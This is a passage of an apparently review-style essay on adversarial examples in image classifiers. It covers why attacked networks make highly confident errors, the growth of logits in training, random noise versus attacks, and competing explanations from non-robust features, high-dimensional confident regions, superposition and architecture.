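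The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker choose how confident the error will be by setting a margin κ. At the default κ of 0, the search gains nothing by going past the point where the two classes tie. A κ of 5 requires a two-class confidence of at least 0.993. Carlini and Wagner raised κ as far as 40 to test whether more strongly misclassified examples were more likely to fool a second network. They trained two digit classifiers, each on half of MNIST, and used one to generate the examples. The share that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20. When the second network had a defence called defensive distillation, they needed κ = 40 to reach 100%. The difference between κ = 20 and κ = 40 could hardly be seen in the first network's confidence, which is already above 99.99999% at κ = 20.

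Researchers often call an adversarial example strong if the network is very confident in the wrong label. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) took a photograph of an arctic fox and made three versions that a ResNet-50 labelled "radio" with a confidence of 1. The highest logit was about 100 in the first version, 500 in the second and 4,000 in the third. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52. All three versions got the same confidence because computers store numbers with limited precision. With two classes, a logit gap of about 17 is enough for the confidence to round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic.

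Confidence can also fall as an attack becomes more extreme, if the attack raises the logits of two wrong classes together. One network classified an image of an apple as a "radio" with 75% confidence when its top two logits were about 39 and 38, and with 57% confidence when they were about 523 and 522. As the attack continued, such examples became more likely to fool a second network while the first network's confidence stayed near 60%. The same happened with examples on which the first network's confidence stayed near 100%.

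Ozbulak and colleagues did not limit the size of the perturbation and required only that the result be a valid image, so attacks limited to 8/255 may be unable to produce logits of 4,000. Their result is still a good reason to report logit gaps as well as confidence, because an error with 60% confidence may come from an attack that barely crossed the decision boundary or from one that went far beyond it and raised the logits of two classes at once.

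### Training keeps enlarging the logits

The size of the logits before the attack also matters, and the usual training loss has no built-in limit on it. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one image is

L = log(1 + e^(−g)).

The loss is 0.127 at g = 2, 0.018 at g = 4 and 0.0003 at g = 8, although the label is right in all three cases. The slope of the loss is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, so it approaches zero as p approaches 1 but never reaches it. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by any number above 1 reduces the loss on every image, with two classes or with many. Only something outside the loss, such as weight decay or the end of training, stops the logits from growing. This accounts for the growing confidence that Guo and colleagues described.

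Suppose training doubles b and every weight in the worked example. The clean image then has g = 4 and a confidence of 0.98. The attack at 8/255 shifts g by 9.6, to −5.6, and the confidence in the wrong label is 0.996 instead of 0.94. The two labels still tie at a perturbation of 3.3/255. The larger logits make the error more confident but no easier to cause, and dividing them by a temperature of 2 would undo the change exactly.

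Real training does more than rescale a finished network. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), some conventionally and some adversarially. On CIFAR-10, the standard networks classified 94.5% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained networks, tested after 40 epochs, classified 74.0% of clean images and 41.5% of attacked images correctly.

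During standard training, the highest logit rose for all the training images, and its distribution became nearly symmetric around a high average. In the adversarially trained networks, it stayed low for all but a few images until late in training, when it became large for most training images but not for test images. Cross-entropy evidently raises logits in adversarial training too, but more slowly, probably because perturbed images are harder to fit.

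The gap between the top two logits was most often close to zero in the adversarially trained networks, and rarely above 5, while it was much larger in the standard networks. When the top two logits are nearly equal, confidence can't be far above 50%. This helps explain why adversarially trained networks are less confident in both right and wrong answers.

Within the adversarially trained networks, however, the images with large gaps were the most likely to withstand an attack, so a small gap doesn't itself protect an image. Seguin and colleagues also tested whether they could transfer robustness by copying logits. They trained "student" networks on clean images to reproduce the logits of an adversarially trained "teacher", and the students reached 30.4% accuracy under attack. They then kept the teacher's logit values but assigned them to the classes in the order that a standard network ranked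 them. Students trained on these hybrid targets scored 0% under attack. Small logits are therefore not enough to make a network robust.

Adversarial training also changes which images a network is confident about. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by confidence and found that standard and adversarially trained networks placed 11.8% of them very differently, compared with 1.1% between adversarially trained networks. Dividing all logits by a single temperature would leave most of the ranking intact, so adversarial training must do more than shrink them. All the networks had the same architecture, so architecture did not cause these differences, but other architectures might respond differently to the same training.

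### Why random noise rarely does this

An attack works because it gives each pixel's change the same sign as that pixel's weight, whereas random noise matches the signs only by chance. Suppose noise moves every pixel of the worked example up or down by 8/255 with equal chance, and all weights have the same absolute size. Each pixel still changes g by 0.0016, but about half of the changes raise it and half lower it. Their sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0016 × √3,072 ≈ 0.09. The attack changed g by 4.8, which is about √3,072 ≈ 55 times that standard deviation. To change the label, the noise would have to shift g by 23 standard deviations.

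*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that, for linear classifiers with n-dimensional inputs, random noise must be roughly √n times as large as an adversarial perturbation, in Euclidean length, to change the label. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) finds that nonlinear classifiers also withstand random noise if the boundary between classes isn't too curved. It also covers an attacker who can choose the worst direction only from a randomly selected set. As that set grows, the result moves smoothly from the random case to the fully adversarial one.

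Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, a paper co-written by the mathematician Desmond Higham, give an explicit bound. Take an image at distance r from a flat boundary and add noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around it. The probability that the noise changes the label is at most

½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

When R is ten times r, the bound is 0.49 in three dimensions and about one in ten million with 3,072 inputs. In a high-dimensional space, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that leads straight to the boundary, so even long random steps make hardly any progress towards it. Sutton and colleagues prove related bounds for boundaries that curve, but not too steeply.

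They tested the idea on convolutional networks that distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these vulnerable images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to a fixed multiple of the length of the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 caused an error for 0.17% of the vulnerable images at twice that length, 2.57% at five times, and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet, even at ten times the length, random perturbations caused errors on only 2.5% of vulnerable images for a ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG-19, an older convolutional network.

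The bound applies to noise measured by its Euclidean length. Sutton and colleagues warn that noise with a fixed L∞ size gets longer as the number of pixels grows, so its chance of causing an error need not shrink towards zero. The bound also requires the images to lie some distance from the decision boundary. In a model where that distance shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, random noise continues to cause errors at a steady rate.

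Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for an attack in both training and testing. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by ε. Under the fast gradient sign method, it still misclassified 86.2% of images, with an average confidence of 97.3%. The results without noise training were only slightly worse, at 89.4% and 97.6%. Sutton and colleagues likewise found that training with large random noise lowered accuracy a lot but barely reduced vulnerability. By the same reasoning, an architecture that remains well calibrated on noisy images could still make very confident errors under attack.

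### Where the linear account falls short

A linear classifier is not necessarily vulnerable just because its input has many dimensions, although the formula ε · n · m seems to imply this. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) repeats Tanay and Griffin's objection that the logits also grow in proportion to n. Suppose two classes differ by 0.2 per pixel on average, and a linear classifier gives every pixel a weight of magnitude m, with its sign matching the direction of the difference. If the decision boundary is midway between the classes, g is 0.1 · n · m for a typical image, and the attack reduces it by ε · n · m. The n cancels, so the attacker needs ε above 0.1, or about 25/255, however large the image is.

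Linearity in many dimensions makes a confident error possible but doesn't guarantee one. The weights must also make the output sensitive to patterns that do little to separate the classes. When Galloway and colleagues trained logistic regression models to distinguish 3s from 7s, the model with the highest accuracy on clean images was the most vulnerable. All the models were linear and had the same number of inputs, so their learned weights caused the difference in vulnerability.

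Deep networks are also nonlinear. If they were linear, a single gradient step would be the best possible attack, and repeated smaller steps would add nothing. Carlini and Wagner compared the two methods on ImageNet, allowing perturbations as large as necessary. Both methods always moved the image out of its correct class, with equally small changes. But when the target was a randomly chosen wrong label, the single step succeeded for 2% of images and repeated steps for 99%. The gradient at the original image is thus much more useful for leaving the correct class than for reaching a particular other one.

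The noise results also don't match the flat-boundary bound. At ten times the adversarial length, the bound gives each random draw about a one-in-ten-million chance of success, so 2,000 draws should almost never succeed. On CIFAR-10, they succeeded for about 41% of the vulnerable images. Either the gradient attack often missed the nearest part of the boundary, or the boundary curves around the images. A ReLU network becomes exactly linear far enough along any straight line from the data, but a perturbation of 8/255 doesn't move an image that far. The sum of the absolute gradients at an image can therefore help predict how quickly the logits will start to move, but researchers have to run the attack to find out how confident the final error will be.

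### What a comparison must hold fixed

The confidence of an error depends on the network, the attack and the budget. Suppose a second classifier has weights and a constant b half as large as those in the worked example, so its g is 1 on the clean image. A perfect minimum-norm attack leaves both classifiers at a confidence of 0.50, so they look identical. A loss-maximising attack at 8/255 produces errors with a confidence of 0.94 in the first and 0.80 in the second. But if the second is tested at 16/255 and the first at 8/255, the second reaches 0.98 and looks worse.

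Two tests that use the same named attack may not be equivalent. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. Some of the code contained errors, and many implementations returned the last image they had tried, even if an earlier one was better. Attacks also differ in how many times they query the network, so Cinà and colleagues capped the number of queries. The stopping rule also affects confidence, because an attack that stops as soon as the label changes will produce less confident errors than one that uses its whole budget.

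## The view that architecture matters little because the causes are shared

The two mechanisms behind confident errors don't depend on how a network's layers connect. Small pixel changes add up in any network whose logits respond almost linearly, and minimising cross-entropy favours larger logits in any network trained that way. Researchers who think architecture matters little have looked for other shared causes in the statistics of logits, the training data and the geometry of image space. Their view requires both that attacks succeed on every network and that the shared causes largely determine how confident the errors are. There is much less evidence for the second claim.

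### One law for many networks

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, measured how errors increase with the perturbation budget. They defined adversarial error as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack. For small budgets, it followed a power law:

adversarial error ≈ A · ε^B

With an exponent B of 1, doubling the budget doubles the error. With an exponent of 2, doubling the budget quadruples it. The exponents hardly varied between networks, but they did vary between attacks:

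| Networks | Attack | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large ImageNet networks, two of them adversarially trained | Fast gradient sign | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Linear, fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST | Fast gradient sign | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | 0.99 |
| Fully connected network on MNIST | PGD | 1.3 |
| ImageNet networks | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.2 |
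| MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks | Least likely class | 1.8 to 2.5 |

The MNIST networks included thousands with randomly chosen designs. Cubuk and colleagues also found an exponent of 1.2 for a network that had memorised digits with shuffled labels, so the law can hold even when a network has learned nothing useful.

They explain the exponent of about 1 as follows. Order the logits from highest to lowest, h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ …, so that the logit gap is Δ = h₁ − h₂. A small attack moves each logit along a nearly straight line,

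hⱼ(ε) ≈ hⱼ + ε · Γⱼ,

where Γⱼ is the rate at which the attack changes logit j. For an attack limited in L2 norm, Γ = JᵀJv / ‖Jv‖. Here J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every pixel, and v contains the derivative of the loss with respect to every logit. The label changes when the second logit catches up with the first, which happens at a budget of

ε̂ = Δ / (Γ₂ − Γ₁).

In more than 95% of successful fast-gradient attacks with budgets below 50/255, the second-ranked class was the first to catch up with the top-ranked class, although another class could do so sooner.

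Γ varies from image to image, so Cubuk and colleagues replace it with its average over the dataset. If s is the average of Γ₂ − Γ₁, the attack succeeds on every image with a gap of at most s · ε:

error rate ≈ P(Δ ≤ s · ε)

It remains to work out how common small gaps are. Suppose that the logits are independent random draws from the same distribution. For the top two to be within a tiny distance of each other, one of the other logits must land in a narrow interval just below the highest. The probability of this is proportional to the width of the interval, so

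P(Δ ≤ s · ε) ≈ C · s · ε,

where C is the density of images with gaps near zero. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. The constants C and s differ between networks, but the exponent doesn't.

The logits of a trained network are not independent, so Cubuk and colleagues checked the result against real ones. They compared the logits of NASNet-A, an ImageNet network, with five million sets of ten random logits. The gap between the top two logits had essentially the same distribution near zero in both. The agreement was worse for gaps between the top logit and much lower-ranked ones, probably because real logits are correlated.

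The derivation assumes that an attack mainly helps the second-ranked class. It therefore doesn't cover the attack in the last two rows of the table, which pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

### What the law leaves open

The ImageNet networks followed the law only for budgets below 0.2/255, which is a fifth of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record and a fortieth of a budget of 8/255. At 0.2/255, all the ImageNet networks had adversarial errors of 10% to 25%, and NASNet-A, with no adversarial training, did better than two adversarially trained networks. At larger budgets, adversarial training helped, and the errors eventually levelled off. So the networks were most alike at budgets far smaller than those researchers normally test.

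The law doesn't determine confidence either. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes its errors more confident but no more common, as doubling them did in the earlier example. With two classes, if the attack shifts the unscaled logit gaps by 1 and small gaps are evenly distributed, the average confidence in the errors rises from 0.62 to 0.93, while A and B stay the same.

Cubuk and colleagues tried to reduce errors by making small gaps rarer, adding a term to the training loss that rewards confident predictions. On MNIST, this widened the gaps and improved accuracy under white-box attacks, but did not significantly improve it under black-box attacks. Part of the white-box gain may therefore have come from extreme confidence weakening the attack's gradients, the problem that Croce and Hein later found in published defences. A network trained this way would probably also be more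 confident in its remaining errors.

The same paper contains evidence that architecture matters for robust accuracy. Cubuk and colleagues used an automated search to design 9,360 small networks for CIFAR-10 and trained each for ten epochs on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Among those with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under a fast-gradient attack at 8/255 varied by 22 percentage points. The standard deviation was only 2.6 points, so most designs performed similarly and a few were much better or worse. Robustness correlated strongly with clean accuracy but only weakly with the number of parameters.

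A second search, which used PGD in training, found an architecture with 3.5 million parameters. Its accuracy under PGD was 17% higher than that of a 4.9-million-parameter architecture chosen for clean accuracy alone. The smaller architecture reached 50.1% under white-box PGD and 93.2% on clean inputs, compared with 50.0% and 87.3% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. These figures predate AutoAttack, which might lower them. Cubuk and colleagues concluded that architecture plays an important role in robustness, although the law has the same form for all networks. But the search measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the better designs were also less confident when wrong.

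The same limitation applies to theoretical work on whether adversarial examples exist, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Even a proof that every network has adversarial examples would not show whether networks label them with 51% or 99% confidence.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

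E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, including faint patterns that people don't notice. An attacker can reverse these patterns without visibly changing the image.

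To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each training image, they chose a target class, perturbed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A perturbed photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, though a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

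| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. The new networks did far better, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. The last row is the stricter test, because a network trained with every dog labeled "cat" will call real dogs cats and score very badly if it relies on what people can see. The network scored 43.7%, so it learned a good deal from the faint patterns even though the visible ones matched the wrong class.

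In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They started from unrelated images and altered them until an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the original training images. A new network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way was fairly robust. When they used a standard network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to make the images. This supports the idea that vulnerability comes from the data and not from a particular arrangement of layers.

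Other researchers soon tested the idea. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found that the perturbations towards random classes also strengthened some robust features, which could account for a small part of the accuracy in the second row of the table. This doesn't explain the last row, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and could not be used to train a new network to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability may have other causes too. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied to the published comments in *Discussion and Author Responses* and credited the commenters with refining their understanding of adversarial examples.

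*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. If such bugs are common, the data can't fully explain adversarial examples, and architecture could affect how many bugs a network has.

Different architectures also learn the non-robust features to different degrees. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. This suggests that attacks transfer because networks learn similar features, but also that architecture affects which features a network learns.

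### Why the best possible classifier can be confidently wrong

The data-based account also offers a reason for high confidence. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds of the same shape around different centres. For the best classifier, the effect of a shift in the input depends on its size relative to the clouds' width in that direction, so a tiny shift in a direction where the clouds are narrow is strong evidence for the other class. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the clouds are equally wide in all directions.

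A one-dimensional example shows how this affects confidence. Suppose that a faint pattern has an average strength of 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of the first class at strength x are

2 · 0.02 · x / 0.01² = 400x.

The classifier that uses this formula is perfectly calibrated and about 97.7% accurate, and no classifier can do better. At x = 0.02 its log-odds are 8, so its confidence is 0.9997. An attack that lowers x by 8/255 takes the log-odds to about −4.5, which gives the classifier 0.99 confidence in the wrong class. The classifier has no layers, so layer design could not have caused this error.

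But a different training objective would change this. Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the clouds were wider in the narrow directions. If the classifier used a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.01, all the log-odds would be a quarter as large, and its confidence would be 0.88 on the clean input and 0.76 on the attacked one. A classifier with a single feature would still mislabel the attacked input, but one with several features would also rely more on the more robust ones. This fits the finding that adversarially trained networks are less confident in both right and wrong answers.

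*Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* gives nearly the opposite account of such narrow directions, attributing fragility to networks learning too little from them. Gradient descent converges slowly where the data vary little, but a network needs these subtler features to be robust if the directions in which the data vary most don't separate the classes. The remedy under the earlier account is to discourage networks from using faint features, while the remedy under this one is to train networks until they use those features properly. Both remedies change the training and can leave the architecture as it is.

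### Regions of confident inputs

Salvatore and colleagues object that non-robust features can't be the only cause, because robust networks do more than ignore certain features. They study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class c, which they call the class's perceptual manifold:

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here x can be any image, including static. If the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction of image space, they argue, some part of it is likely to lie close to any given photograph. An attacker would then need only a small change to move a picture of a truck into the set. Of the accounts considered here, only this one includes confidence in its definition.

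To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise, adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the chosen class, and stop when it passes 0.9. They repeat this many times and measure how much the resulting images vary in each direction. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the main directions, the effective dimension is the participation ratio:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2.

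For a standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second method, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, the ratio for a ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

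Salvatore and colleagues found much the same in a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. CLIP learns to match images with captions and has no fixed classes, so they defined each region by its similarity to a text. They required a similarity of 0.6, although real photographs usually reach only about 0.3. The ratio was above 135,000 for phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". A string of random letters gave a statistically indistinguishable result.

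Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness, the more robust ones generally had lower ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust, which is still about 25 times the figure for photographs. In one of the more robust networks, some samples from the regions with the lowest ratios looked like horses, dogs or deer, whereas all the samples from standard networks looked like noise.

### What the dimension measures

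For standard networks, the participation ratio may mostly reflect the noise that sampling started from. Pure noise has equal variance in every direction, so its true ratio on CIFAR-10 is 3,072. The ratio measured from N noise images is lower, about D / (1 + D/N) in D dimensions. For the million samples that Salvatore and colleagues used, this gives 3,063, almost exactly what they report for the standard network. For a million noise images of ImageNet size, it gives about 130,800, which is also close to the reported figure.

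The sampling stops as soon as confidence passes the threshold. In the least robust networks this takes only a tiny change to the noise, so the samples have nearly the same variance as the noise. The high ratio doesn't show that the high-confidence region fills most of image space, because thin sheets or scattered patches that lie close to every noise image would give the same result.

The short distance is important because it means that a slight change to almost any noise image can give a standard network more than 90% confidence in a chosen class. Salvatore and colleagues also started the search from photographs, for one class, and the distances were slightly shorter than from noise. Starting from noise does not always produce a high ratio either. The most robust networks scored about 250 from the same kind of starting point, and the search had to change the images much more for those networks.

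*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study that started from photographs instead of noise, also found high dimensions. It took a random flat slice of image space through a training image and searched it for an image in the region that the network assigned to another class with over 50% confidence. Two flat sets usually intersect if their dimensions add up to at least that of the whole space, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. So if slices with d dimensions are just large enough to hit the region reliably, the region has about 3,072 − d dimensions. This estimate was over 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet, and it was also close to 3,072 for a small convolutional network, a WideResNet and a vision transformer. That is good evidence that the geometry is similar across architectures. But the search could go any distance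 from the photograph, so it doesn't show that a confident error lies within a small perturbation budget.

Fort and colleagues also found that higher dimensions were associated with better accuracy and more robustness to random noise and other common image corruptions, while Salvatore and colleagues found that they were associated with less robustness to attacks. These findings can both hold because the corruptions were not adversarial. Still, low dimension can't be enough to make a network robust to attacks. Fort and colleagues measured much lower dimensions in networks trained on only 250 images, and there is no reason to expect those networks to withstand attacks.

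The 0.9 threshold also complicates comparisons between networks. It captures ordinary predictions in a standard network but only unusually confident ones in a robust network, whose usual confidence is 60% to 70%. With two classes, 0.9 confidence requires a logit gap of 2.2. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 raises the required original gap to 4.4, which shrinks the region without changing robust accuracy. Part of the fall from 3,060 to 250 may therefore come from the difference in the networks' usual confidence. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold relative to its usual confidence on clean images.

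A region's dimension is also a poor measure of its volume. A cube half as wide as image space in every direction has all 3,072 dimensions but only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume. Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model, with each region as an ellipsoid, to show why a region of higher dimension should be closer to a random image. The squared distance from the image falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A perturbation of 8/255 on every pixel has a squared length of only 3, so the model explains why distance falls as dimension rises but not how attacks can be so small.

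The figure for people is even less certain. Photographs of cats may have about 10 effective dimensions, but people also recognise cats in photographs with visible static, and the set of such images extends in every direction. The set of all images that a person would confidently call a cat therefore has more dimensions than the set of cat photographs.

### Features that share directions

A newer explanation starts inside the network. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may need to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or a particular texture. It can do this if the features' directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, then reading feature j from the layer's activations h gives

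vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The sum is interference from other features. It is usually small because few features are active in an ordinary image. An attacker can activate many features slightly, each in the direction that makes their interference add up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition could be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units and varied how often the features were active. Rarer features led to more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. They found signs of the same reduction in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, but they couldn't test whether superposition causes the vulnerability there because nobody can yet control it directly in a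 real network. They also suggest that a new network can learn from the relabelled dataset because the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with each other.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue more narrowly that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. In a small artificial task, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between class directions, and PGD found nearly the same one. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Superposition also explains transfer between networks in this task. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when independently trained networks arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data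 forced them into the same arrangement.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues gave vision transformers a narrow layer just before the output and tested whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes but 0.16 when it had ten, though attacks still succeeded. Overlap between class directions therefore explains little about attacks on a network whose last layer is wide enough, although features in earlier layers may still interfere.

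Even if superposition causes vulnerability in every kind of network, architecture could still matter, because the designer chooses how many dimensions each layer has. Training can also reduce how many of those dimensions the network uses. In vision transformers without the narrow layer, stronger weight decay reduced the effective number from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improved calibration on clean images, so a setting that makes confidence more reliable on ordinary inputs may also give an attacker more interference to exploit.

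## The view that layers and wiring change confidence under attack

Even if every network has adversarial examples, a network's design may affect how confidently it misclassifies them. That confidence depends on how steeply the logits change with the image, and a designer can influence this slope through the type of unit, the layers that shrink the image, and explicit limits on the slope. The theoretical argument for this view starts with inputs very far from any photograph.

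### What happens far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU network assigns nearly 100% confidence to some class if its input moves far enough in almost any direction.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so the point αx can't come back to a region it has left, and since there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one for good. From then on the logit of class k is

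fₖ(αx) = α · (vₖ · x) + aₖ,

where vₖ and aₖ are the slopes and the constant for that class in that region. Unless two classes have identical slopes, one class has the largest vₖ · x for almost every x. Its lead over each of the others then grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns the growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1. If the lead between two classes is 0.5α, for example, confidence is 0.92 at α = 5 and 0.993 at α = 10.

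The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, as well as average and max pooling, because all of them keep the network piecewise linear. Rewiring a ReLU network therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Dividing the logits by a temperature T doesn't either, because the input then just has to move about T times as far to reach the same confidence.

Radial basis function (RBF) networks behave in the opposite way. In the version that Hein and colleagues analyse, the logits are

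fₖ(x) = Σₗ wₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

with one term for each training example xₗ. Far from all the training examples every term fades to zero, the logits become equal, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Each probability is within η of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training example is at least

(1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kη)),

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, A = 100, γ = 1 and η = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough.

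An adversarial example, however, is close to a photograph. Hein and colleagues point out that their ReLU theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and αx soon leaves it. They multiplied images of random noise by growing factors until their networks reached 99.9% confidence, and for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 the median factor was 8.1. A noise image the size of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 32, so multiplying it by 8.1 moves it by about 227. Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 moves a photograph of the same size by at most 1.7. The theorem covers the slopes in the outermost regions but not those near photographs. A ReLU network could be almost flat around every training image, and an RBF network with a large γ could be very steep there.

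The same paper shows that training can lower confidence under attack even in an architecture that the theorem applies to. Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about noise images and about the most confidently classified points within 0.3 per pixel of those images. The networks never saw an attacked photograph in training. On CIFAR-10, their average confidence on test images attacked with PGD at a budget of 0.1 (about 25/255) was 0.633, compared with 1.000 after ordinary training, and their error rate on clean images was slightly lower. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, average confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.369, but on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 0.999 to 0.863. These averages include any attacked images that the networks still classified correctly. The theorem still held after this training. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence on noise rose from 8.1 to 45.3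 on CIFAR-10 and didn't change on CIFAR-100.

Hein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only a different architecture can solve the problem of high confidence far from the training data. That seems right, but it is a different problem from confident errors on imperceptibly perturbed images, such as the panda classified as a gibbon.

### Softmax, maxout and RBF networks under one attack

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* contains the earliest comparison on inputs close to real images. The table compares the earlier figures for softmax and RBF networks with those for maxout networks. Maxout units output the largest of several linear functions, so they are piecewise linear, like ReLU units. All the figures are for the fast gradient sign method.

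| Network | Data and budget | Error rate | Average confidence on errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The maxout network made fewer errors than the softmax classifier but was more confident in them, so ranking architectures by robust accuracy can give a different order than ranking them by overconfidence. The RBF network has no softmax, so its confidence can fall below 10%, the minimum for a ten-class softmax classifier's top prediction. Part of the gap between the softmax classifier's 79.3% confidence and the RBF network's 1.2% therefore comes from the output layer.

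Goodfellow and colleagues also took the maxout network that had assigned nearly all random noise to some digit and changed only its output layer. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit reduced the share of noise images with a probability above one half from 98% to 68%, and the average confidence in those cases from 92.8% to 87.9%. For an RBF network the share was zero. The output layer evidently matters for inputs that belong to no class, though most of the maxout network's confidence remained after the change.

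Combining networks helped very little. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member.

These results show that a different kind of unit can make errors far less confident, but they can't show how much of the difference between the softmax and maxout networks is due to their layers. The networks also differed in depth and clean accuracy, and nobody applied temperature scaling to their logits.

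### Thousands of designs with one training recipe

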